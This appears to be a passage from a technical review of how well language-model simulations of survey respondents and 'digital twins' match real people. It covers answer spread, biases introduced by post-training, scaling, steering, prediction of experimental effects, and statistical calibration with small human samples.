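Zhang and Ma ran these checks on four recent models, using a questionnaire on five broad personality traits. The models often reproduced the clusters at least partly, but no comparison between people and twins showed metric invariance. For more than half of the questions, the strength of the link between question and trait differed significantly between people and twins, and the links were often stronger among the twins. This pattern matches the high correlations between questions that Park and colleagues found.

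One model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced all five clusters under every prompt, including one that contained only the task. Correct clusters are therefore weak evidence that a twin has captured anything about its human, because a model can probably infer from the wording alone that "talkative" and "outgoing" belong together. The twins' individual answers improved only when the prompt contained information relevant to personality, and a well-chosen subset of a person's answers worked almost as well as all of them. On a second dataset, the human answers did not form five clean clusters, so a simulation that produced them would have been tidier than the human data.

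Zhang and Ma also tested whether twins share people's biases in judgment. Each of six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects observed in the original human sample. In one task, people's estimates of the number of African countries shift towards a number they have just seen, but three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, more than 92% of the time. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people refused it, compared with between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins, depending on the model. Refusing is a form of omission bias, which Cheung and colleagues had found to be stronger in models than in people on other moral dilemmas. Whether models show more or less of this bias than people therefore depends on the dilemma.

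The researchers also simulated respondents to a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic and changed the date or the recent events in the prompt. For most models this made almost no difference to the twins' accuracy, even though the models usually recognised the date they had been given. This insensitivity to time would be a serious problem for anyone using twins to track how opinion changes.

### Too moderate, or too trusting

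Simulated people can give answers with low spread whether they are too moderate or too extreme. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care System Trust*, gave 500 twins a ten-item questionnaire about distrust of the health care system, with each item scored from 1 (most trusting) to 5 (most distrustful). They compared the answers with those of 400 jurors in Philadelphia, published in 2004.

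| Item | Average, twins | Average, people | Standard deviation, twins | Standard deviation, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item C | 3.95 | 3.82 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Medical records stay private | 1.90 | 2.63 | 0.32 | 1.18 |
| I receive high-quality care | 1.42 | 2.64 | 0.58 | 1.10 |
| Average over all ten items | 2.80 | 3.18 | 0.60 | 1.14 |

On item C, the twins' average was close to the human average, but their standard deviation was so small that at least nine in ten twins must have answered 4. Almost none strongly agreed or disagreed. Wu and colleagues found that the twins' answers generally clustered near the middle of the scale. In this sense the twins were too moderate, and a hospital that relied on them would underestimate how many patients deeply distrust it.

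The item about high-quality care shows the opposite problem. An average of 1.42 is only possible if at least 58% of the twins chose the most trusting answer. On four of the ten items, however, the twins scored higher than people on distrust. They agreed more than people did with seven of the ten statements, including both favourable and critical ones, so a tendency to agree may explain part of the result.

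The human benchmark is also weak. The jurors were not the people the twins represented, they all lived in one city, and they answered about two decades earlier. Trust may have differed between the two groups, but a change in opinion is unlikely to explain why at least 88% of the twins gave the same answer about medical records.

### Differences between groups

A simulation can exaggerate the difference between two groups even if it makes the members of each group too similar. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, demographic prompts raised the correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology from 0.26 to 0.57. The answers showed almost no overall lean to the left or right, because the simulated liberals were too reliably liberal, the simulated conservatives were too reliably conservative, and these errors cancelled out in the average. A study of political polarisation that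 used these prompts would overstate how divided the country is. Prompts based on interviews and survey answers closed about 60% of the gap between the two correlations.

The evidence is less direct for ethnic groups. Park and colleagues found a gap in accuracy of 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted racial groups, depending on the prompt. The first version of the paper reported that interviews reduced this gap, but in the revision the gap was larger with interviews alone than with demographic prompts. These figures measure accuracy, so they can't show whether the simulation exaggerated differences between groups.

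Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested four models against 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. They found that the models misrepresented groups and lost much of the variety within each one. They also warn that prompting a model with an identity can imply that one trait determines what a person thinks. They advise caution in replacing human participants whenever their identity is relevant to the task.

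One reason for these errors is that it's hard to change one trait of a simulated person while keeping the others the same. In Zhang and Ma's example, a model told that a person is 65 may also treat the person as retired, less healthy or on a different income. A researcher who changes only the age in the prompt may then mistake the effect of these assumed traits for an effect of age.

Some groups repeat their own answers less reliably, so even a perfect twin would match them less often. When Park and colleagues retested people, consistency differed by 3.5 percentage points between education groups and by 3.9 between income groups. When the simulation used both interviews and survey answers, its accuracy differed by less, 2.7 and 2.6 points respectively. The mega-study did not adjust for consistency when it compared groups, so some of its representation bias may come from differences in how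 reliably people repeat their answers.

### Whether agents act on their traits in conversation

Some researchers want simulated people to talk to one another, for example to study how opinions spread. This requires an agent's survey answers to predict how it behaves in conversation. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested this with nine small open models. They gave each agent a demographic profile and asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how much it favoured a topic and how open it was to persuasion. Pairs of agents then discussed topics ranging from taxes to Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and another model rated their final agreement from 1 to 5.

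Simple comparisons looked realistic with Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers examined most closely. Agreement averaged 3.76 when two agents had given the same preference and 1.90 when their preferences were as far apart as possible. Agents that were more open also agreed more.

Most of the nine models passed the simple tests, but no more than one passed any given detailed test. Telling both agents to take a firm stance should have made opponents disagree more, but it raised their agreement by 0.20. Among pairs with opposite views, the least open agents agreed the most. Two agents who both liked something reached an average agreement of 4.8, while two who both disliked it reached only 2.6.

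The researchers based their expectations on theories of human behaviour and did not have people hold the same conversations, so real pairs might also fail some of these tests. The model that rated the conversations may have contributed to the gap between shared likes and shared dislikes, if it mistook criticism of the topic for disagreement between the speakers. The rating is a less likely explanation for the finding that a firm stance made opponents agree more. The agents drifted towards agreement in ways their survey answers did not predict, so a simulated debate might end in consensus because of the model.

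### How a choice of settings can decide the result

Mooney and colleagues cite an early study by Bisbee and colleagues, who found in 2024 that simulated respondents matched people's average opinions but varied far less than people do. The simulated answers also changed with the wording of the prompt and over time. Researchers now have many more models and settings to choose from.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, measured how much researchers' choices in setting up a simulation matter. He simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, any of which a researcher could defend. They combined nine models with different settings for randomness or reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic information, and three ways of presenting the questions. The questionnaires measured belief in a just world (the idea that people get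 what they deserve) and gut feelings about white and Black Americans.

The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the real participants and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, given detailed demographics and asked one question at a time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the correlation to zero, and raising it to 1.5 made the correlation −0.18.

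With 85 respondents, a correlation of about 0.21 is statistically significant by the usual test. A researcher could therefore report a strong positive relationship between the two scales, a strong negative one, or none at all, and describe a reasonable method in each case. Even an honest researcher who keeps adjusting a prompt until the results look sensible will tend to stop when they match what the researcher expected. Research on people has the same problem, but each new attempt requires recruiting new participants, while rerunning a simulation may take only minutes.

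The sample of 85 people was small, and the human data were unstable. When Cummins repeatedly split the participants in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations' typical error of 0.26. However, every configuration simulated the same 85 people, so chance differences in who took part can't explain why the configurations disagreed with one another. The configuration that most often beat the human benchmark used no demographic information, so it could not have been representing particular people.

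Checking a simulation against one known result did not solve the problem, because configurations that ranked participants more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the scales. In a second study, Cummins repeated Argyle and colleagues' test, which compared the links between survey answers in human and simulated data. Across 66 configurations, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Without human answers to check or correct a simulation, a researcher can't tell which end of that range their configuration is closer to.

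## How training shapes the regularity and the bias

A researcher can choose the prompt, the temperature and the model, but the model's developer has usually already trained it to favour some answers over others. The best way to find out what a stage of training does is to compare the same model before and after that stage. Many comparisons instead involve models that differ in several ways at once, so they show only a correlation.

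### From many writers to one preferred answer

A base model learns to predict what different writers say. Suppose 60% of the relevant text favours answer A to a question and 40% favours answer B. The model's predictions are most accurate if it gives A a probability of about 60%, so repeated sampling produces a mix of both answers.

Post-training has a different goal. In a common form of it, people compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings as a number called the reward. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If this training fully succeeds, the new probability of an answer y is

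P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward for A is only 0.25 higher than for B, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of A by e^2.5, or about 12. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 18, and the 60/40 split becomes 95/5.

The model is now more consistent, with two independent answers agreeing about 90% of the time instead of 52%, but it has also lost most of the spread in its answers. If the raters had preferred B by the same margin, the split would have become 11/89, and the model would also have been wrong about which answer is more common.

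A persona prompt has to overcome this concentration. Suppose only 30% of a certain kind of writer favour A, so that adding the persona divides the odds of A by 3.5. The base model then gives the correct 30/70 split. In the post-trained model, the same division lowers the odds from about 18 to about 5, so the simulated person still chooses A 84% of the time.

Real models can behave differently, because post-training also teaches them to follow instructions. A model may respond to a persona so strongly that its answers move to the opposite extreme, as they did in Horton's later dictator games. Either way, the split in its answers is unlikely to match the real group's.

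### Opinion surveys before and after post-training

An early study found a loss of spread in models' answers and a change in whose views they reflected. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They compared the probability each model assigned to each answer with the share of people who chose it. A score of 1 means the two distributions match, and the score is lower when more probability would have to move, or move further along the answer scale, to make them match. On a question with two options, if a model gave 95% probability to an option that 60% of people chose, it would score 0.65.

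| Political group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The post-trained model was further from every group, but its score fell about twice as much for very conservative people as for liberals. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which no large group of Americans would. Its lean depended on the topic, since it expressed conservative views on religion. Persona prompts usually moved models modestly closer to the group they named, but didn't fix any of these problems.

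This evidence is correlational. OpenAI hadn't fully described how it built these models, so they may differ in more than post-training. A high score also doesn't prove that a model has learned much about public opinion. OpenAI's small base model, ada, scored higher than davinci for all five groups, perhaps because a weak model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers is never very far from the responses of a divided public.

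*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Hu and colleagues and one by Sorensen and colleagues, as evidence that post-training reduces the variety in models' opinions and behaviour. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced omission bias to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Post-training may also make choices more regular, since the base version of GLM-4.5 had by far the lowest score on the ladder test.

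Rewarding correct answers could explain why some simulated people know too much. Aher and colleagues named this pattern the "hyper-accuracy distortion" in 2023, and it has persisted in newer models, including the digital twins that almost always gave the correct number of African countries. But the twin studies compared finished models with people, so they can't show which stage of training is responsible.

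### Ethical training and caution

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, changed a model themselves, which gives stronger evidence about cause. They fine-tuned separate copies of the base version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be harmless, helpful or honest, and another copy to be all three.

The base model mostly described itself as risk-neutral, while the copy with all three kinds of training called itself risk-averse in 98% of its answers. Self-descriptions are weak evidence, but the model's choices changed in the same direction. The researchers gave each copy $10 and asked how much it would put into an asset equally likely to double the investment or lose it. The copy with all three kinds of training was the most cautious, and the gap between it and the base model was clear at larger stakes. It also preferred safer mixtures of American shares and government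 bonds.

Telling the models to love risk didn't easily reverse the change. A researcher who uses such a model to simulate entrepreneurs could therefore find that they all invest like cautious savers, whatever personas the model is given.

Ouyang and colleagues also had the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predict future investment. The average score was 0.124 for the base model, 0.050 after training for harmlessness, and 0.001 after all three kinds of ethical training. After all three, the scores alone no longer predicted companies' later investment, although training for just one quality had improved the predictions.

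These results come from one small model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, and commercial post-training may have different effects. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested had also been post-trained, yet they chose between gambles much as a risk-neutral decision-maker would.

### What greater size improves

A larger base model might learn a more accurate mixture of writers. Ziems and colleagues tested this with 85 models of 0.2 to 12 billion parameters that shared a design and a source of training text. The models had to predict how demographic groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, and what participants chose in a large collection of psychology experiments. They also had to predict how Americans in a long-running study answered in 2019, given their earlier answers.

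Training a model with more computing power reduced its errors on all three tasks, and computing power accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation in error. Ziems and colleagues then tested 35 existing base models of up to 70 billion parameters and estimated how much more computing power further progress would require.

| Task | Best result | Further progress | Extra computing power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
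| Opinions in Myanmar | Mismatch of 0.48 | Mismatch near zero | 83 times |
| Choices in one reward-learning experiment | 72% correct | 90% correct | About 40 times |
| Americans' answers in 2019 | 65% correct | 70% correct | Over 1,000 times |

The mismatch in the first row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The estimate that 83 times more computing power would eliminate the mismatch looks too optimistic, because it extends a straight line down to zero. If the mismatch instead follows the kind of curve the researchers use to define scaling, with the same slope, that much computing power would only reduce it to about 0.16.

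Models that did better on general benchmarks were also better at simulating some populations, but not all. General ability explained 60% of the variation in models' accuracy for Canada but only 6% for Pakistan. The link was stronger for places whose large cities appeared more often in a sample of training text. This is only a correlation across countries, but it is what we would expect if models learn opinions from what people write.

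Larger models are unlikely to do better on at least a third of the psychology experiments. The difficult ones include some on risk aversion and one in which participants could use the reward from one option to guess the rewards from others. Models also had trouble with experiments on how people differ, for example in patience. Part of the error on risky choices may be unavoidable, since a person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next.

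Ziems and colleagues then fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the experiments. Larger models still did no better on four of the five hardest tasks. They did do better on the fifth, an experiment on patience, so the base models may have been unfamiliar with the population in that experiment. Because the study covered only base models, it can't show whether larger commercial assistants simulate people better.

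### Training on the full range of answers

If post-training removes spread by rewarding one answer, developers could instead train a model on the shares of people who chose each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a Llama 3.2 model of 1 billion parameters that had already been through post-training. For each question, the training minimised

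−Σ P(y) log Q(y)

where P(y) is the share of people who gave answer y and Q(y) is the model's probability for it. On a 60/40 question, this is lowest when the model also answers 60/40.

Raising the temperature is an easier way to add variety. Sampling divides the log odds between two answers by the temperature, so restoring a 95/5 split to 60/40 takes a temperature of about 7. At that temperature, an 80/20 split on another question becomes 55/45, whatever people think about that question. When the model favours the answer that fewer people choose, a higher temperature can bring its split closer to even but can't make it match people's, because the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

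Jo compared both approaches on Pew survey questions.

| Method | Average distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model, on new questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question requires knowing how people answered it, which is what a simulation is meant to predict. The fine-tuned model did almost as well on questions it had never seen. Jo also trained the model on one of eight topics at a time, and its answers improved on almost all of the others. Training on politics, for example, made answers about trust in institutions much more accurate.

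However, fine-tuning on survey questions made the model worse at a general knowledge test. Jo fine-tuned another copy on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books. That copy did better on the knowledge test, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines.

Jo's training data contained only the share of Americans who chose each answer, so a model trained on it could match those national shares without learning who holds which opinion.

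### Models that return probabilities

Decision models are a new class of AI model that read a question and return a probability for each listed option in a single step, without writing text. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models, using published data on people's choices. Developers hadn't trained these decision models to imitate people, but the researchers suggest doing so next.

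The first comparison used an American survey that asks how a household would change its spending if its earnings rose or fell by 10%. The four most capable decision models all matched the spread of people's answers more closely than any language model did. All but two of the language models had a mismatch between 1.22 and 2.47, while giving all seven options equal probability would have produced a mismatch of only 0.66. The language models clustered on a few answers even though each prompt described a different household.

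In classic economic games, the same four decision models again matched the spread of people's choices more closely than the language models did, but the language models were better at giving typical answers. Saxena and colleagues measured typicality by how often a model's answer was more popular among people than a randomly drawn person's answer. If a model always gives the most popular answer, no person's answer can be more popular, so some language models scored higher than people did.

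The third dataset came from real applicants for a call-centre job. They chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home, at varying wages. As the wage gap changed, applicants' choices shifted gradually from one job to the other, and so did those of the better decision models. Language models tended to switch abruptly at a certain wage. An estimated 25% to 30% of applicants had chosen at random, which none of the better models reproduced. The researchers removed these random choices before comparing how applicants' and models' choices shifted with the wage gap.

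The advantage may come partly from how the researchers collected the answers. They used the decision models' stated probabilities, but estimated the language models' distributions by sampling one answer at a time. The model that gave 200 identical answers could still describe the correct split, so a fairer test would also ask the language models for the whole distribution. A decision model's 60/40 split might also reflect uncertainty about the best choice and match a divided public only by coincidence.

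### Changing one trait at a time

Some researchers want to adjust a single trait, such as willingness to take risks, by small amounts. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, did this by changing the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it was answering. In one version of this method, called steering, they replaced the activations h with

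h′ = h + λw

where w is a direction that separates the model's risky choices from its safe ones, and λ sets the size of the change. In another version, they used a second network to split the activations into features that people can label, and then strengthened two features related to risk.

Simulated people chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of a prize that varied in size. A risk-neutral person would start to gamble when the prize reached 100 tokens.

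| Change to the model | Prize at which it started to gamble |
|---|---|
| None | About 125 |
| Persona described as "barely risky" | About 125 |
| Persona described as "slightly risky" | 20 to 25 |
| Risk features strengthened moderately | About 75 |
| Risk features strengthened more | 65 to 70 |

No attitude to risk can justify gambling for 25 tokens when 50 are available for certain, because the gamble pays less even if it succeeds. With the persona, the simulated people had acted out a stereotype of risk-taking. Strengthening the features changed their choices more gradually and led to choices that a real risk-lover might make.

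Steering wasn't always better than prompting. Fan and colleagues also put invented example answers in the prompt and varied how many of those answers were to gamble. In the lottery, this hardly changed the prize at which the model started to gamble. But in a game about accepting or rejecting a share of 100 tokens, varying the examples gradually moved the lowest offer the model would accept from about 10 tokens to 40. As with personas, researchers who use steering still need human data to decide how strong to make a trait.

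Training on text by people with a given personality didn't work in one recent test. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) fine-tuned two small models on about 582,000 forum posts and lines of dialogue labelled with Myers-Briggs personality types, which describe a person by four either-or traits, such as extravert or introvert. The models then acted out conversations, and three other language models guessed the speakers' types.

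The share of traits that the judges identified correctly fell after fine-tuning, from 70% to between 58% and 60% for the Ministral model and from 66% to between 60% and 61% for the Qwen model. The judges often disagreed, so these numbers are uncertain. The training text may have been unsuitable, as one fine-tuned speaker criticised someone and then signed off with "Love you lots!" Psychologists also question how reliable Myers-Briggs types are, so the labels may have taught the models little about personality.

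### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes making models more consistent by giving them many budget tasks during training and penalising each model by 1 minus its CCEI. The penalty needs no human ratings, because it depends only on whether the model's choices are consistent with one another. Developers could also describe the same budget in several ways, to penalise models like GPT-3.5, which became inconsistent when prices were restated. Andrews does not report training a model this way.

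Consistency can also be a by-product of training for something else. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts made its forecasts contradict one another less.

In a related experiment, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, fine-tuned Chronos-2 on consistent choices. Chronos-2 is an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers and doesn't process language. To generate the training data, they simulated 50,000 consumers by drawing random purchases and keeping those that didn't violate GARP. They then used the fine-tuned model to predict the choices of 154 real people in an experiment with three goods.

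Only 20 of those people satisfied GARP, and their average CCEI was 0.870. Even so, training on perfectly consistent consumers reduced the error by 31% when the model predicted one choice ahead, and by 17% to 18% when it predicted five to fifteen choices ahead. At ten choices ahead, predictions improved for 121 of the 154 people and got worse for the other 33.

Consistent training data can therefore help a model predict inconsistent people. One likely reason is that the data teach the model how purchases respond to prices, and people's choices partly follow that pattern even when they make mistakes. But Aguiar and Kashaev didn't fine-tune a version on invented consumers who violate GARP, so some of the gain may come from learning that spending has to fit a budget.

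How consistent a model should be depends on its use. A financial adviser should have a CCEI as close to 1 as possible, because its contradictions cost clients money. A simulated person should be about as inconsistent as the real one. A simulation of these 154 people should produce about 20 who satisfy GARP and an average CCEI near 0.87, but Andrews's penalty would push everyone's CCEI towards 1. Accurate forecasts don't guarantee realistic inconsistency either, since a model can predict someone's purchases well on average while being more consistent than they are.

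## When simulated answers count as evidence about people

Digital twins' answers correlate only about 0.20 with those of the people they represent. But many social scientists run experiments to find out whether a message or policy changes the average answer, which doesn't require predicting individuals. Language models have a much better record at predicting these average changes.

### Predicting the results of experiments

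The strongest evidence for simulation comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, July 2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a simple experiment of this kind, some participants read a message and others don't, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

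The researchers gave GPT-4 each experiment's materials and answer scale, along with profiles of invented participants that included details such as age, education, ethnicity and party. GPT-4 estimated how these participants would answer in each condition, and the researchers calculated the effects from its estimates. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

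The correlation stayed high even for the many studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training text ended, though GPT-4 might have read about some of the others during training. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also predicted well, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model.

GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters overestimate effect sizes in the same way, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

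GPT-4 also did less well on 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though it still matched the pooled forecasts of experts. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, often on a single outcome, so a forecaster can't do well just by knowing which subjects people change their minds about most easily. That may be why the correlations were lower.

### Why the effects can be right when the answers are wrong

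An experimental effect is a difference between averages, so some errors don't affect it. If a model overstates support by the same amount in both conditions, subtracting one average from the other removes the error. Too little variation between simulated people doesn't affect the difference either, because it doesn't change the averages.

In an invented example, a model simulates people's ratings on a sliding scale from 1 to 7 and gives the same rating for everyone who sees the same message.

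| Message | Average rating, people | Rating, model | Effect, people | Effect, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 5.0 | | |
| A | 4.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 4.2 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 4.4 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The model's ratings are at least one point too high, its simulated people never disagree, and its effects are twice as large as the real ones. But its effects correlate perfectly with the real ones, so a campaign that used the model would choose the best message. A pollster who used it would overstate support and find no opponents.

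Halving every effect would correct the sizes in this example, but not in general, because the exaggeration varies between studies. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui and colleagues (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and found effects two to three times as large as people's. The exaggeration was even greater in the revised study by Park and colleagues.

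Part of the exaggeration can arise because simulated answers vary too little. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers, so if simulated answers have half the standard deviation of people's, the same difference looks twice as large. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that at low temperatures, answers barely varied and the effects came out too large.

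### Effects that people didn't show

In tests by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects reported in the original studies, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The models did worse on socially sensitive topics.

To interpret the first of those ranges, a researcher also needs to know how often models produce an effect when people don't. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that, depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not statistically significant among people were significant in Cui's simulations. Some of those human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. But if simulations give a significant result about as often when people show no effect as when they do, a significant result in a simulation hardly helps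 a researcher decide whether an effect exists.

Wong and Maier (2026), in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, report pilot results that point the same way. They simulated experiments from Many Labs 2, a large project in which psychologists repeated published studies with new participants. About half of the original findings in the selected studies had replicated. Wong and Maier ran the simulations with and without personas, which included personality traits as well as demographics, and checked how often the models' results matched the Many Labs 2 results in direction and statistical significance.

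| Studies | Agreement, with personas | Agreement, without personas |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| Original finding held up in people | 55.6% | 16.7% |
| Original finding did not hold up | 14.3% | 0% |

Using personas made the variance of the simulated answers 2.4 times as large and brought the results closer to people's, but most results still disagreed with the human ones. The figures in the last row are probably low because the simulated answers usually showed an effect where the human replication did not. The percentages match 6 of 16 studies with personas and 1 of 13 without, so the numbers of studies must be small.

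*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* reached a more hopeful conclusion from 14 studies in the same project. Models seldom reproduced findings that had failed to replicate in people, and they reproduced some of those that had replicated, so a simulation might help identify doubtful findings. The two papers used different models and prompts. Those choices affect how much simulated answers vary, which affects statistical significance, so they alone could explain the disagreement.

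Neither result contradicts the correlation of 0.85, because a model can rank effects correctly across many experiments and still be wrong about whether a particular effect is significant.

### A larger simulated sample

When researchers survey people at random, a larger sample gives a more accurate estimate. A larger simulated sample only gives a more precise estimate of what the model will answer. If 50% of people support a policy but the model's simulated people support it 60% of the time, adding more simulated people will tend to bring the estimate closer to 60%, not 50%.

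| Simulated answers | Typical 95% interval | How often the interval contains the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% | A little under half the time |
| 1,000 | 57.0% to 63.0% | Practically never |
| 10,000 | 59.0% to 61.0% | Practically never |

With 10,000 answers, the true value is about 20 standard errors from the estimate. The extra answers make the estimate look more certain without bringing it closer to the true value. A random sample of 25 people has a standard error of 10 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided, so even an unlimited number of these simulated answers is about as accurate as that sample.

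The usual error bar includes only the randomness of sampling, so it doesn't show the bias. To detect the bias, researchers need some answers from real people, and Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using those answers.

### Heuristic validation

In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matches people on some tasks and then rely on its answers to related tasks without statistical correction. To show the match, they may compare the direction or size of effects, measure how well the model predicts individual answers, or ask judges to tell simulated answers from human ones. Some also compare a model's internal activations with brain scans.

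Some of these checks are weak evidence that a simulation is realistic. Judges might find every simulated answer plausible without noticing that a thousand simulated people all gave the same one. Checking whether a model's choices follow economic theory has a different problem, which is that people often depart from the theory. In the 2023 budget experiment, GPT-3.5 passed GARP more often than people did, so its closer fit to the theory made it less like the participants.

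Researchers also differ in how far they generalise from these checks. Some generalise only to a game with more rounds or more players, while Centaur's developers claim that their model, which was trained on psychology experiments, can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

Using simulated answers as direct replacements for real ones requires strong assumptions. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Validating language models as study participants* summarises two conditions from work by Ludwig and colleagues. First, the model's training text must not have included the study's materials. Second, the statistical conditions that make the analysis valid for human answers must still hold for simulated ones, which in practice means that the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. Without these conditions, a researcher would need strong assumptions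 about how the tested prompts represent all the relevant ones.

Small errors can violate the second condition. Suppose a message raises people's support by 2 percentage points, and the model overstates support by 1 point among people who haven't read it and by 4 points among those who have. The simulated effect is then 5 points instead of 2. The errors could differ in this way if the message hinted at what the researcher hoped to find and the model's answers shifted toward that result.

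The same thing can happen when a study compares groups. If a model overstates men's support by 2 points and understates women's by 2, the errors cancel out in the average of a sample with equal numbers of each, but the simulation still shows a 4-point difference between men and women that doesn't exist.

A successful check on one task can't rule out such errors on another. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider heuristic validation useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming a hypothesis.

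### Statistical calibration

Calibration combines a small human sample with a larger simulated one and uses the human answers to remove the model's bias. The researcher surveys n people and simulates the same n people, then simulates many more people from the same population. The estimate of the average human answer is

Ȳ + λ(S̄_N − S̄_n)

where Ȳ is the average real answer, S̄_n is the average simulated answer for the people surveyed, S̄_N is the average for the additional simulated people, and λ is a weight.

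For example, suppose 52% of the 400 people surveyed support a policy. Simulations of those 400 people give 60%, and simulations of 100,000 others give 62%. The model predicts that the people surveyed are slightly less supportive than the population, so the researcher should adjust 52% upwards. If λ is 0.5, the estimate becomes 52 + 0.5 × (62 − 60) = 53%. The model overstates support by about 8 points among the 400, but the subtraction removes this bias because both simulated averages contain it.

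To find out how much precision this adds, suppose the researcher can simulate an unlimited number of people, so that S̄_N has no sampling error. The variance of the estimate is then

(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / n

where σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers, and r is the correlation between the two across people. The variance is lowest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_S. With this weight, the second term becomes −2r²σ_Y² and the third becomes r²σ_Y², which leaves

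σ_Y²(1 − r²) / n

The variance with human answers alone is σ_Y²/n, so calibration multiplies it by 1 − r². This means n people with calibration give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) people without it. With a limited number N of additional simulated people, r² in this formula becomes r² × N/(N + n).

| Correlation r across people | 400 simulated people added | 4,000 added | Unlimited number added |
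|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 408 | 415 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 457 | 518 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 530 | 721 | 784 |

The table shows the effective sample size of 400 human respondents after calibration. At a correlation of 0.2, roughly that of current digital twins, even unlimited simulation adds the equivalent of only 17 people. Participants in the 2023 budget experiment received $6 each, so 17 more people would cost about $100 at that rate.

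If the real and simulated answers have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.2, setting the weight λ to 1 instead of 0.2 makes the variance 1.6 times as large as with human answers alone. The 400 people would then give only as much precision as 250 people would without the simulated answers.

Calibration assumes that the people surveyed and the additional simulated people are random samples from the same population. If the 400 people are unusually political volunteers, for example, the method won't correct for that. The researcher must also use the same model and prompt throughout, and shouldn't tune the prompt on the answers of those 400 people, because the simulations may then fit them better than everyone else and the two biases will no longer cancel out. In practice the researcher has to estimate λ from the data, which can introduce a small error when the human sample is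 small.

### Why the gains are small

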